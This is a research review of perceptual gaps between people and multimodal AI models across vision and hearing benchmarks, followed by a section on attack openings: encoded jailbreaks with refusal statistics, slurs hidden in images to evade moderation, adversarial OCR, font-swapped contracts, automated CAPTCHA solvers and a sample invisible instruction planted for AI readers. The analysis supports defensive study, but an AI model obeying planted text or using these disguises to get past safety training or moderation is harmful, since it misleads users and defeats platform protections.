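Following a rope through a tangle takes a series of looks, each of which depends on remembering where the last one ended. Zhang and colleagues designed ActiveVision, a set of puzzles from July 2026, around tasks of this kind. Its 85 puzzles, five for each of 17 tasks, involve counting scattered things, following a path or comparing shapes. A program draws each puzzle from random curves and outlines, which are hard to describe briefly. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic scene, such as loops of rope on driftwood.

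Without tools, GPT-5.5 did best, solving nine of the 85 puzzles (10.6%). It scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three puzzles, but these counts are too small to rank the models reliably. People solved nearly all of the puzzles, so the image generator can't have often made a reference answer wrong by changing a crossing or losing a region.

When counting, the models missed a larger share of the objects as the true number rose. When following a path, they usually went wrong in the first one or two steps, and they never completed a route on the three tasks that ask for every stop in order. An answer counted only if it was entirely right, but partial credit would not have helped much with routes that went wrong so early.

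When comparing two panels, models tended to answer that nothing had changed. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 missed 73% of the real differences and reported false ones in 21% of identical panels. At medium effort and above, it missed every real difference and reported no false ones. More reasoning made it more cautious without helping it see the differences. Going from no reasoning to the maximum raised GPT-5.5's score from two to nine of the 85 puzzles, at nearly a hundred times the cost per puzzle.

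Writing code helped much more, but two of the three agents could still hardly follow a path. Of the 25 path-following puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved one, Claude Opus 4.8 solved three, and Claude Fable 5 solved ten.

### Everyday pictures

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about pictures. The tasks include reading labels, tracing lines and judging which way something faces. A question could enter the test only if three people, working separately, all answered it correctly, so the human score is 100% by definition. The team then removed questions that models could already answer reliably.

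GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9%. The scoring was generous, because a model got credit if any of its three tries was right. Su and colleagues don't mention the models using tools, and they tested no Claude or Gemini models.

GPT-6 Astra's scores varied widely between tasks. It got 84.0% on tracing lines but only 27.5% on counting, which was still the best counting score of any model. The older GPT-5.6 Sol got 28.0% on tracing lines.

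In some errors, the models gave a likely answer instead of what the picture showed. One picture shows the misspelled word "cirto" in a jagged comic-book bubble. Four leading models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all twelve tries. In another picture, a panda is hidden in zigzag stripes, and the models named a cat, a tiger or a fox. *GestaltBench* reports similar difficulty with hidden figures.

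The counting questions are less clearly a test of easy perception. In one, 106 rings have the same colour as a marked ring. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Three people counted all 106, but few would call that effortless. The annotators could also zoom in on the original picture, so part of the difference may come from how people and models received the image.

### What a scene implies

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out what a scene implies but does not show. Its 522 questions include whether a car would fit between two parked ones and why a person in a video stops running after a bus. Twenty people scored 93.1%, while the best of 25 models in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% without tools. Gemini 4 Argon leads a later ranking from Scale Labs with 55.4%, but the margin of error on each score is about four points, so the two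 models are effectively tied.

When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so it could not have guessed most answers from the questions alone. Models did worst on questions about people's intentions and social roles, where GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1% and people scored 89.1%. Most models also found videos harder than still pictures. Giving GPT-6 Astra up to 500 frames instead of 10 raised its video score by 17.9 percentage points, so a low frame limit can explain much of a poor score on videos.

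Only part of this shortfall comes from perception. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the failures to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. Another 41% came from failing to infer something out of sight or unstated, and about 5% from faulty logic.

Tools helped models notice visible details. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it worked as an agent that could inspect the material repeatedly. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% as an agent, the best result. Across four such comparisons, failures caused by a missed cue fell from 154 to 110. But enlarging a flat picture does not add information about depth, and failures in which a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space barely changed, going from 102 to 101.

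### Why the scores differ so much

The same models appear in several of these tests, so we can separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary questions, one try | 87.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Everyday pictures, one right in three tries | 37.2% | 65.6% | 100% by selection |
| What a scene implies, one try | 30.0% | 53.6% | 93.1% |

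Each column shows one model, whose score falls by more than 40 percentage points from top to bottom. The gap between the elementary questions and ActiveVision is even larger. Without tools, GPT-5.5 scored 84.5% on single tries at the elementary questions and 10.6% on ActiveVision.

One reason is how the researchers filtered the questions. A question could enter *Humanity's First Exam* because one small model got it wrong once in four tries, so it might be easy for a stronger model. Su and colleagues removed questions that models answered reliably, which leaves a harder set. Guo and colleagues relied on human writers and reviewers, who cut 3,466 draft questions to 522. They rejected many drafts that required only careful looking. They also rejected drafts on which reviewers disagreed, and doing so would have raised the human score.

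Another reason is that a single answer can require many details. Suppose a model reads each detail in a picture correctly 95% of the time. It will then get all the details right in a question that depends on 40 of them about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). This can explain why models so often fail at long counts, but it does not fully explain the failures on ActiveVision's routes, where models were often wrong from the first step.

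The newer GPT-6 Astra made 75% fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the elementary questions, 45% fewer on everyday pictures and 34% fewer on what a scene implies. The gap is closing on all three tests, but fastest on the elementary questions, where it was already small.

ActiveVision's published results only cover models from before the GPT-6 generation. Su and colleagues found a large improvement in line tracing, which suggests that newer models would do better on ActiveVision, but the lines in Su's test may be much simpler than ActiveVision's tangles.

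*Humanity's First Exam* is the most relevant score for a model that will read street signs, while ActiveVision is a better guide for one that will trace wires through crowded circuit diagrams.

### Hearing

People can often follow one voice in a crowded room. In April 2026, Chong tested whether models can do the same, as a possible basis for an audio CAPTCHA. A speech program read out common-sense questions, and the model chose from five written answers. Chong then added café noise, random noise or two quieter voices to the recordings.

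| Model | Clean speech | Café noise | Random noise | Two other voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 50% | 59% | 48% |
| Voxtral Small | 73% | 31% | 46% | 40% |
| GPT Audio Mini | 46% | 23% | 20% | 27% |

Guessing would score 20%. The clean recordings are a matched control, and they show that the added sound lowered scores. With two other voices added, Gemini 3 Flash lost about half of its advantage over guessing. But it also missed a quarter of the questions on the clean recordings, so hearing was not its only problem.

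Chong did not test people, so the size of the gap between them and the models is unknown. People also lose words in noise, and Chong acknowledges that the task may be hard for those listening in a second language. The test would already be too weak as a CAPTCHA, because a bot using Gemini 3 Flash would pass about half the time.

Speech can also make a model miss other sounds. *SCENEBench* (March 2026) tested whether models could identify a background sound in a clip that also contained speech. They averaged 13.6% on artificial mixtures and 45.0% on real recordings, in which the speech often did not cover the whole sound. They averaged 3% when judging how a noise moved in real recordings. The researchers suspect that the models focus on transcribing the words, much as vision models read the small characters in ASCII art and miss the shape.

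Results on other hearing tests are mixed. In *RAIL* (June 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 76.8 points across a range of listening skills and people averaged 63.3, but people still led every model on the basic sound processing part. *MRMAD* (August 2026) tested whether listeners and models could notice and identify damage to a recording. Three audio professionals scored about 99% on each of its three tasks, and three ordinary listeners scored between 81% and 94%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to them.

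*Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) compared how well people and models identify actions by their sound. In September, the average person scored 86.4% on the easier recordings and the best model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 78.0%. On the harder recordings, the figures were 58.0% and 50.0%. These gaps are much smaller than those for vision, even though the best models on these hearing tests were older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

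The table gives the best published result for each of the main tasks.

| Task | People | Best model | Tools | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary questions, one try | 90.8% | 97.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | No | November 2026 |
| Elementary questions, sixteen right in a row | No figure | 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | No | November 2026 |
| Puzzles that need repeated looking | 96.1% | 10.6% (GPT-5.5) | No | July 2026 |
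| Puzzles that need repeated looking | 96.1% | 50.6% (Claude Fable 5) | Yes | July 2026 |
| Everyday pictures, one right in three tries | 100% by selection | 65.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | None mentioned | November 2026 |
| Counting in everyday pictures, one right in three tries | 100% by selection | 27.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | None mentioned | November 2026 |
| What a scene implies | 93.1% | 55.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | None mentioned | By December 2026 |
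| What a scene implies, 388 of the 522 questions | 93.1% on all 522 | 59.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes | October 2026 |
| Spoken questions with two other voices | No figure | 48% (Gemini 3 Flash) | None mentioned | April 2026 |
| Actions identified by sound, easier recordings | 86.4% | 78.0% (Qwen3-Omni) | None mentioned | September 2026 |

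## Why do the gaps exist, and why do they close?

Perceptual gaps have several causes, and a single model can fail on different inputs for different reasons. Sometimes the vision encoder doesn't capture the necessary details in a usable form, or it does but the rest of the model doesn't use them. Many gaps have closed after researchers trained a model on such inputs or altered the picture, and nobody has shown that any gap is permanent.

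In most vision-language models, an adapter converts the vision encoder's output into the form that the language model uses for tokens. Researchers can look for the cause of a failure by training the parts separately, reading the numbers inside the model, or changing the picture. Only changing the picture works on a closed commercial model, so most of the evidence comes from open models much smaller than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

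### Details that the encoder does not pass on

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Turing Eye Test in *Position*. It has 490 pictures of hidden words, warped characters, characters in coloured dots and fused Chinese characters. The researchers tested 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, and don't mention giving them tools. On a single try, the best models got one picture right. Worked examples barely helped the three models that were given them.

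The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on three of the four kinds of picture. They updated different parts of the model in each run.

| Part trained | Hidden words | Warped characters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Adapter only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| All parts | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

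In the encoder-only run, the model read about nine in ten pictures even though the adapter and language model were unchanged. The existing connection can therefore carry the information, and the language model could evidently name the characters once the encoder supplied them in a usable form. This counts against the broader conclusion of Gao and colleagues that converting a picture into text-like numbers destroys spatial detail, so models need a design that lets them return to the picture while they reason. The gains did not extend to tasks in other visual styles, so the encoder had learned these particular kinds of picture rather than how to see better in general.

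Encoders also have trouble with small objects. *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that changes of only a few pixels can make a model miss an object. This is likely because a small shift changes how the object is divided between patches.

Patch size also mattered in *Do You See Me*, a benchmark that Kanade and Ganu (2026) based on psychologists' tests of human perception. Its 2,612 questions include counting shapes in a cluttered picture and choosing the piece that completes a partly drawn figure. Fifteen people averaged 95.8%, while six commercial models from 2024 and 2025 averaged about 48%. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 56% on flat drawings and 53% on three-dimensional scenes. Kanade and Ganu set the difficulty based on where GPT-4o began to fail often, so the gap partly reflects their design. In a separate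 experiment, accuracy dropped sharply as they shrank the shapes toward the size of one patch, about 14 pixels.

### Details that hide the shape

Fine detail can also cause models to miss what an image shows. *SemVink*, by Li, Cai and Wang (2025), introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated scenes that each hide a word or an object. Eleven models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each found at most 5.4% of them when asked directly. Even when the question named the right answer and asked whether it was there, no model scored above 10.7%. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model scored between 91% and 100%.

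Shrinking a picture adds no information, so the full-size pictures must have contained enough to find the answer. The protocol also allowed hints with the small pictures, so a model that tends to say yes could have gained some points from them. But the same hints did little at full size, so they cannot explain most of the improvement.

Shrinking a picture removes fine texture, but it also makes each hidden letter cover fewer patches. To separate these effects, Gao and colleagues shrank pictures of hidden words and then enlarged them again, which removes the texture but keeps the letters large. This hurt performance, while shrinking alone helped, so the number of patches a letter covers may matter as well as the texture. *SMSP* (2026) attributes more of the problem to texture, and reports that models recognised hidden characters better when they received several versions of a picture processed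 at different strengths.

The right amount of processing depends on the model. In *Now You See the Hate* (2026), the small model Qwen2-VL-2B scored 17.0% on the original HC-Bench pictures and 2.7% when they were shrunk to 64 pixels. It scored 98.2% when given seven differently processed views of each picture.

### Details that the model has but does not use

A probe is a small program used to read a particular fact from the numbers inside a model. If the probe succeeds where the model fails, the model contains the information but does not use it. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported such a case with two small open models. Probes of their encoders were over 99% accurate at a task about two circles and at counting line crossings, although vision-language models often failed at both.

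*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such failures are. The researchers asked two open models about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check whether its internal numbers contained evidence for the right answer. They found such evidence for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

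The probe can be wrong too, so the researchers also calculated the minimum share of errors in which the model had the evidence and did not use it. The probe found no evidence for 30% of Qwen's errors. If it correctly identifies missing evidence only 77% of the time, and otherwise reports evidence that isn't there, missing evidence could explain up to 39% of the errors (0.30 ÷ 0.77). That leaves a minimum of 61%, which matches the published figure of 61.0% for Qwen. The published minimum for LLaVA is 77.5%. The researchers estimated the probe's reliability from pictures in which they had made the evidence harder to see.

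They then increased the models' attention to the relevant object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, which supports their interpretation.

Veikherman and colleagues studied the same Qwen model that Gao and colleagues trained, but they found the main problem in a different place, probably because the two studies used different inputs. Ordinary captioned photographs give an encoder many examples of car colours to train on, but very few of words hidden in scenery.

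One reason models ignore visual evidence is that they try to put it into words. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models a shape and asked which of four others matched it, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99.7% on shapes with familiar names, such as stars and circles, and 57.1% on random squiggles. When it reasoned step by step about the squiggles, its score fell to 37.7%. The researchers got 86.1% by directly comparing the model's internal numbers for the shapes, although they chose the layer where this worked best.

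Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the models turn each shape into a word and compare the words. A squiggle has no name, so the models compare vague or invented descriptions. This may also explain why more reasoning did little for vision on *Humanity's First Exam*. Teaching the models made-up names for the shapes improved their scores, and training them on the matching task worked even better. The researchers therefore call the problem a learned shortcut rather than a fundamental limitation.

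### Expectations that override the picture

Models can also answer from what they know about the world instead of what the picture shows. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models miscounted the legs of a three-legged chicken, apparently because chickens normally have two.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Herrington and Swift, 2026) studied a less obvious expectation. The researchers showed models two overlapping circles, one sharp and one blurred, and asked which was in front. The models tended to choose the sharp one, so blurring the edge of the front circle could fool them. The study's code, ANUcybernetics' *vlm-perception*, supports Claude 4.5, Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 models. It varies the circles' colours, positions and amount of blur, and its prompts include step-by-step reasoning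 but no tools.

Herrington and Swift think the cause is probably a verbal rule, "sharp edge means closer", that overrides the picture. The models' written reasoning can show whether they state such a rule, but not whether the rule came from language. Photographs often have a sharp subject in front of a blurred background, so the encoder could have learned the same association without words.

How well people judge depth from blur is also uncertain. Herrington and Swift say that people effortlessly use blur at an object's edge to judge depth. But *Blur and the perception of depth at occlusions* (Zannoli, Love and colleagues, 2016) found that people judged depth order poorly from blur shown on a single screen plane. People would probably still do well with the circles, because the front circle is complete and the other is missing a piece.

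The wording of a question can change a model's answer even when the model has read the picture correctly. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet on well-known illusions. The models gave the illusory answer at most 13% of the time when asked about the physical fact, but 71% to 89% of the time when asked how the picture looked, even if the question had already stated the true answer. The illusory answer need not be an error in the second case, since people see the illusion too. But a tester who asks how something looks may mistake a description of the illusion for a failure of vision.

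### Inputs missing from training

The clearest evidence that missing training data can cause a gap comes from an experiment that created one. Gideoni and colleagues built versions of the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B from an encoder trained to classify images and a separate language model. They joined the two by training on pictures paired with text, but removed every example of certain objects, such as pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes. Although the encoder already recognised these objects and the language model had learned the words for them, the joined model named them in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% for a version trained on the full data.

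Adding the missing data does not always help this much. Kanade and Ganu trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 67,000 new examples of the tasks in *Do You See Me*, and its average score rose only from 40.9% to 51.8%. Many of those tasks require comparing shapes and positions, which may be harder to learn than reading a new style of lettering.

### Three ways a gap closes

Training on a specific kind of input can close a gap quickly, but the improvement is often narrow. The encoder in the Turing Eye Test is one example. Training on tiny text also taught the *Hawkeye* model to read small print.

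Better general vision can close gaps that nobody specifically trained models to close. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image tasks, though Google's Gemini models could not. But *Beyond the Visible* (2025) found that neither larger models nor extra reasoning was enough to judge partly hidden objects, a task on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.4 points below people.

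Tools close a gap by converting the input into something the model can read. Shrinking a picture lets the model read words hidden in it, and motion-analysis code did the same for text in Ghost Font. Gao and colleagues object that giving a model tools does not give it sight. That is a fair point about the model, but a website operator who wants to keep bots out has to stop the whole system, including its tools.

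### A puzzle generator also makes training data

There is a general argument that any automatically generated puzzle will eventually stop working:

1. A widely used test needs new puzzles all the time, because attackers can store the answers to a fixed set.
2. Making them by hand is too expensive, so a program has to generate them, and it has to know the answers in order to grade them.
3. Each puzzle with its answer is a labelled training example, and the program can make as many as anyone wants.
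4. An attacker who has the program, or can imitate it, therefore has an unlimited supply of training data.
5. A model trained on enough of this data will learn to solve the puzzles.

Keeping the program secret helps only a little, because an attacker can collect puzzles from the website and learn from which answers the site accepts. Researchers also publish training sets, such as *CaptchaArena* (2026), a large collection of interactive CAPTCHAs for training agents that use computers.

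The last step of the argument is the weakest. People can solve the puzzles, so a method must exist, but a particular model may not find it through training. The training results in the Turing Eye Test support this step, as does the older network that learned to read numbers in coloured dots from 2,000 pictures. Kanade and Ganu's result counts against it, because a large gap remained after training on 67,000 generated examples. But they trained only one small model, and their generator could have made far more examples. The argument gives good reason to expect that models will learn to solve such puzzles, but it doesn't prove that they will learn to solve all of them.

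### A solver that learns from use

An attacker does not even need labelled puzzles to start. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) describes a solver for picture grids that makes its own training data as it works. This solver, mentioned earlier, scored 85.4% across 16 kinds of object, such as buses and crosswalks.

The solver's fast image classifier takes about 4 milliseconds per square and handles 70% of cases alone. The rest go to a larger vision-language model, which has 7 billion parameters and takes 225 milliseconds. The average is about 72 milliseconds, roughly a third of what it would be if the larger model handled every case.

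Each answer from the larger model also becomes a training example for the classifier. The original classifier could not recognize boats, taxis or tractors, but it can usually learn a new class after one or two encounters, without anyone labelling pictures.

Salman and Bicakci also tested a defence in which a CAPTCHA company uses a copy of the classifier to calculate tiny pixel changes that make it fail. These changes cut the classifier's accuracy from 83% to 0%, but the larger model still scored 75% on the altered pictures. After retraining on the larger model's answers, the classifier recovered to 65%, compared with 71% when it learned from the correct labels.

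The researchers then simulated a year in which the company recalculated its changes every month, and the solver recovered in every round. A teacher that was right only about 70% of the time worked as well as a perfect one, because its mistakes made the retrained classifier harder for the company to copy.

The 85.4% appears to count individual pictures rather than complete CAPTCHAs. If a site required the solver to classify all nine squares correctly and the errors were independent, it would pass about a quarter of the grids (0.854⁹). The real rate could be higher, because mistaking a bicycle for a motorcycle does no harm when the target is a bus. The simulated company also changed only the pixels, not the type of puzzle, so the contest is weak evidence of how quickly the solver could adapt to a new format.

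### What could slow this down

CAPTCHA designers may be able to invent new kinds of puzzle faster than solvers adapt. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed new tasks such as following a curve, even though some flagship models had done well on earlier tests of simple vision. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra could trace most of the lines in *HumanSightBench*, though that task may be easier. A CAPTCHA that lasted a year would be useful. But designers have to create each replacement, test it on people and get it installed on websites, while attackers can automate much of their retraining.

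Even when a model can solve a puzzle, high costs can also deter attackers. Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 used an average of 22,500 tokens per attempt on the ActiveVision puzzles. At its success rate of 10.6%, that is about 212,000 tokens per solved puzzle. Salman and Bicakci's design weakens this defence for puzzles that repeat, because the expensive model only has to teach a cheap one. The defence would work better if each puzzle needed a new method, but such puzzles are harder to generate automatically and may also be harder for people.

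Progress is also uneven between releases. GPT-5.5 was far worse than GPT-4o at recognising animals drawn with text characters, so an upgrade can reopen a gap for someone who relies on one model. A reopened gap offers less protection against an attacker, who can keep using the older model as long as it is available.

### Is any gap permanent?

The most explicit argument for a lasting gap is that pictures and words contain different information. Gideoni and colleagues compared how similar pairs of photographs were with how similar their captions were. On a scale where 1 means identical, one pair of photographs scored 0.96, but their captions scored only 0.44. Because such mismatches come from the data, the researchers expect them to persist however large models become.

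Gideoni and colleagues also looked at relationships such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models placed the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, while vision models did so less than 45% of the time. A linear map, the simplest kind of adapter, preserves these relationships exactly, so it cannot turn word representations into picture representations if a relationship holds between the words but not between the pictures. They conclude that no linear map can align the two.

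But a vision-language model's adapter works in the other direction, from pictures to words. A linear map can discard information, so the words can have a relationship that the pictures lack. The missing relationships therefore do not rule out the kind of map these models need.

The researchers also compared 37 LLaVA models with different encoders. Models whose vision and language parts were better aligned did better on four tests of common visual failures, but hardly any better on two tests of reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that fixing the alignment would remove the failures. LLaVA still recognised 87.3% of the test objects after training on the full data, despite its imperfect alignment. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean* (2026) found that alignment still increases as models become more capable, provided the captions are clean and informative.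 This alignment remains well below that between two models of the same type.

Gao and colleagues' argument is narrower and concerns only current designs, not machine vision in general. But hidden figures like those in their test have long been difficult for AI, and the models in *GestaltBench*, all older than GPT-6, still missed most of them. To show that a gap will last, researchers would need a task that people still find easy and that a leading model fails even with tools and after training on as many generated examples as it can use. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

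## How do differences in reading create openings for attack?

The same input often has several readers. A filter, a program that blocks unwanted content, may check a message before a model answers it or a person sees it. An attacker has an opening whenever two of these readers interpret the input differently, because one may approve or repeat something that only the other understood.

| Readers who differ | Harmless example |
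|---|---|
| The model understands a request and the filter does not | Someone asks for a pancake recipe in code. The filter finds a meaningless string, but the model decodes it and sends the recipe. |
| People read a message and the filter does not | The trees in a picture form the word "picnic". The filter detects only a forest. |
| People and software read different words | A notice displays "Tuesday", but a program that extracts its text gets "Thursday". |
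| The model reads text and people do not | A cookery page contains an invisible line asking AI models to recommend blueberries. |

A difference in reading matters only if a person or model can act on the input. A coded message that gets past a filter does no harm if neither the model nor anyone else can decode it.

### Disguised requests

AI companies give their models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced many jailbreaks to what it called mismatched generalization. A model learns to read from a huge and varied collection of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller one, so it can understand forms of writing in which it has never practised refusing.

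The researchers tested this with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They sent each request in plain English and in a common code, then sorted the replies by hand.

| Model | Request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Coded | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 3% | 94% | 3% |
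| GPT-4 | Coded | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | Plain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | Coded | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely understood the code, so it rarely gave harmful answers. GPT-4 understood it better and gave eleven times as many. But reading ability explains only part of the increase, because the coded version also set conditions on the reply. When only the request was in code, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about three of the 32 requests, compared with one in plain English, and Claude gave none.

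When a model gets better at reading disguised requests, more of them can succeed before training and filters reduce that number. Suppose a model understands a share *r* of disguised requests and refuses a share *s* of those, and a filter stops a share *f* of those it understands but doesn't refuse. The share that succeeds is then *r*(1 − *s*)(1 − *f*).

Suppose an early model understands 5% of disguised requests and refuses 20% of those, with no working filter, so 4% succeed. Its successor understands 95% but refuses only 60% of those, because its safety training never covered the disguise, and 38% succeed. A third model understands 99%, refuses 95% of those, and has a filter that stops 80% of the rest, so about 1% succeed.

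The third stage does not follow automatically from the second. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would not be enough, because each generation also learns to read new disguises. GPT-4 gave unclear replies to a second, less familiar code 62% of the time, and the researchers thought a successor might read it reliably. Training a model against one disguise also leaves it open to others. Claude v1.3 refused every jailbreak based on role play, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but at least one other method worked for each of the 32 requests.

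Attackers have used ASCII art in a similar way, to present a word that a filter would have recognised if they had typed it.

There is little recent evidence on whether the opening has closed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports tests of combined disguises and argues that safety training still doesn't extend as far as a model's abilities. It hypothesizes that a model may resist several disguises individually but fail when an attacker combines them. If that is right, developers have dealt with the familiar disguises without solving the general problem. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 comparison on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

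### Messages hidden in pictures

Websites use moderation systems to find posts that break their rules. To protect people, these systems need to detect what people can see. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to hide 62 slurs and hate symbols in ordinary scenes. Three reviewers could make out the hidden message in 1,571 of the 1,860 pictures. They saw about two thirds of these messages at once and the rest after blurring or shrinking the picture.

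None of six moderation classifiers flagged more than 24.5% of the pictures, and none of nine vision-language models, including GPT-4o, got above 10.2%. The researchers also ran a matched control, in which the classifiers saw the same slurs and symbols shown openly. Three of the six show how differently they behaved:

| Classifier | Slurs, open | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, open | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
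| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |

Hiding the messages was clearly what defeated Q16, since it had recognised most of them when they were visible. SafeSearch missed nearly all of the messages whether or not they were hidden, so its low score on the hidden ones is little evidence of a perceptual gap. The vision-language models also failed to find harmless digits hidden in the same way, which shows that they did have trouble seeing the hidden content. *GestaltBench* found in November 2026 that newer models have the same difficulty with hidden words.

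Blurring a picture and then increasing its contrast helped the models find the messages. But the best treatment varies by picture, so the system in *Now You See the Hate* learns which of the seven views described earlier to rely on for each one. It compares these views with a library of known slurs and symbols. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures it caught and the share of harmless ones it passed, was 93.2%. A system trained only on the unaltered pictures reached 79.5%, and simple rules based on a single filter reached at most about 60%.

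That is a large improvement, but a website would still have trouble using the system. It passed 90.6% of the harmless pictures, so it must have caught about 96% of the hateful ones. Suppose one picture in 10,000 on a website hides a hateful message. In a million pictures, the system would catch about 96 of the 100 hateful ones and wrongly flag about 94,000 others. The real number of false alarms might be much lower, because the harmless pictures in the test all contained hidden digits and most pictures contain nothing hidden. The system also can't name a new symbol until somebody adds it to the library.

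Moderation systems that read only text have a related weakness. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, found that thirteen such systems missed most harmful messages that over 80% of people could recognise from the layout and appearance of the words. The readers knew to look for harmful content, so people scrolling through ordinary posts would probably notice less. Other participants flagged only about 3% of harmless texts, so the high recognition rate was not simply due to suspicion of everything. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) tested camouflaged text in images more naturally, without telling participants that anything might be hidden, but it used only six posts.

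Differences in reading can create openings by accident. Image generators often misspell or distort words, and *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) suggests that these errors may keep moderation systems from understanding hateful text that people can still read. Other images in the study contained openly hateful material and passed every system tested, so better reading would solve only part of the problem.

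### Images that OCR misreads

A small change to a picture of text can leave it looking the same to people but make OCR software read a different word. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, altered pictures of words so that Tesseract read their opposites, such as "fire" for "hire" and "sad" for "glad". They tried 120 word pairs in 16 font styles, and in 14 of the styles Tesseract read the intended opposite at least 90% of the time.

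A single misread word can reverse the meaning of a document. In an altered picture of one email, the OCR program Tesseract read that the United States would "decrease" its forces in Afghanistan, although the word in the picture was still "increase". Such errors also affect programs that work from OCR output. One program that sorted film reviews into positive and negative classified only 5% correctly from altered pictures, although it had classified all of the same reviews correctly before the alteration.

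Song and Shmatikov needed complete access to Tesseract's internal workings, which anyone can download. Their changes also rarely survived printing and scanning, because changes large enough to show up on paper usually made Tesseract reject the picture, though the attack did work on one printed word.

A newer system held up better in a small trial in August 2026. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that transcribes whole pages. They used only the text it returned, as a customer of an online service would, and made at most 181 requests per page. They counted an attack as successful if the new transcript was no more than 5% similar to the original. No attack succeeded on any of the nine pages, and attempts to change chosen details had no effect on the transcript.

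The model's worst failure was on a demonstration page outside those nine. It began repeating itself, and the transcript grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. The similarity was 5.7%, which still narrowly missed the threshold for a successful attack. A page with half its text wrong would also have counted as a failed attack, so zero successes out of nine does not mean the transcripts were reliable.

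The two studies don't show that OCR has become safer since 2018, because the attackers had different advantages. DeepSeek-OCR is free to download, so a real attacker could study its internal workings as Song and Shmatikov studied Tesseract's. Sun and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

### Fonts that display different words

A document stores each character as a number, and a font supplies the shape to draw for that number. A font can draw an "a" wherever the document stores a "3", so a person sees one text while a program that reads the stored characters gets another. Sans AI, described earlier, uses this mismatch to protect writing from scrapers, but the same method can mislead someone who relies on an AI model to check a document.

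*Noroboto* (2026), by the legal software maker Tritium, describes a contract that displays "Maryland" as the state whose law applies but stores "Delaware". Every AI platform in the test reported Delaware when given the Word file, and most also did when given a PDF.

The same platforms did much better when the whole document was disguised. The stored text was then obviously nonsense, so the strongest agents converted the pages to images and ran OCR on them. GPT-5.5 solved an early version by treating it as a code to break. Some free models instead invented the contents, and one named Google as a party to the agreement.

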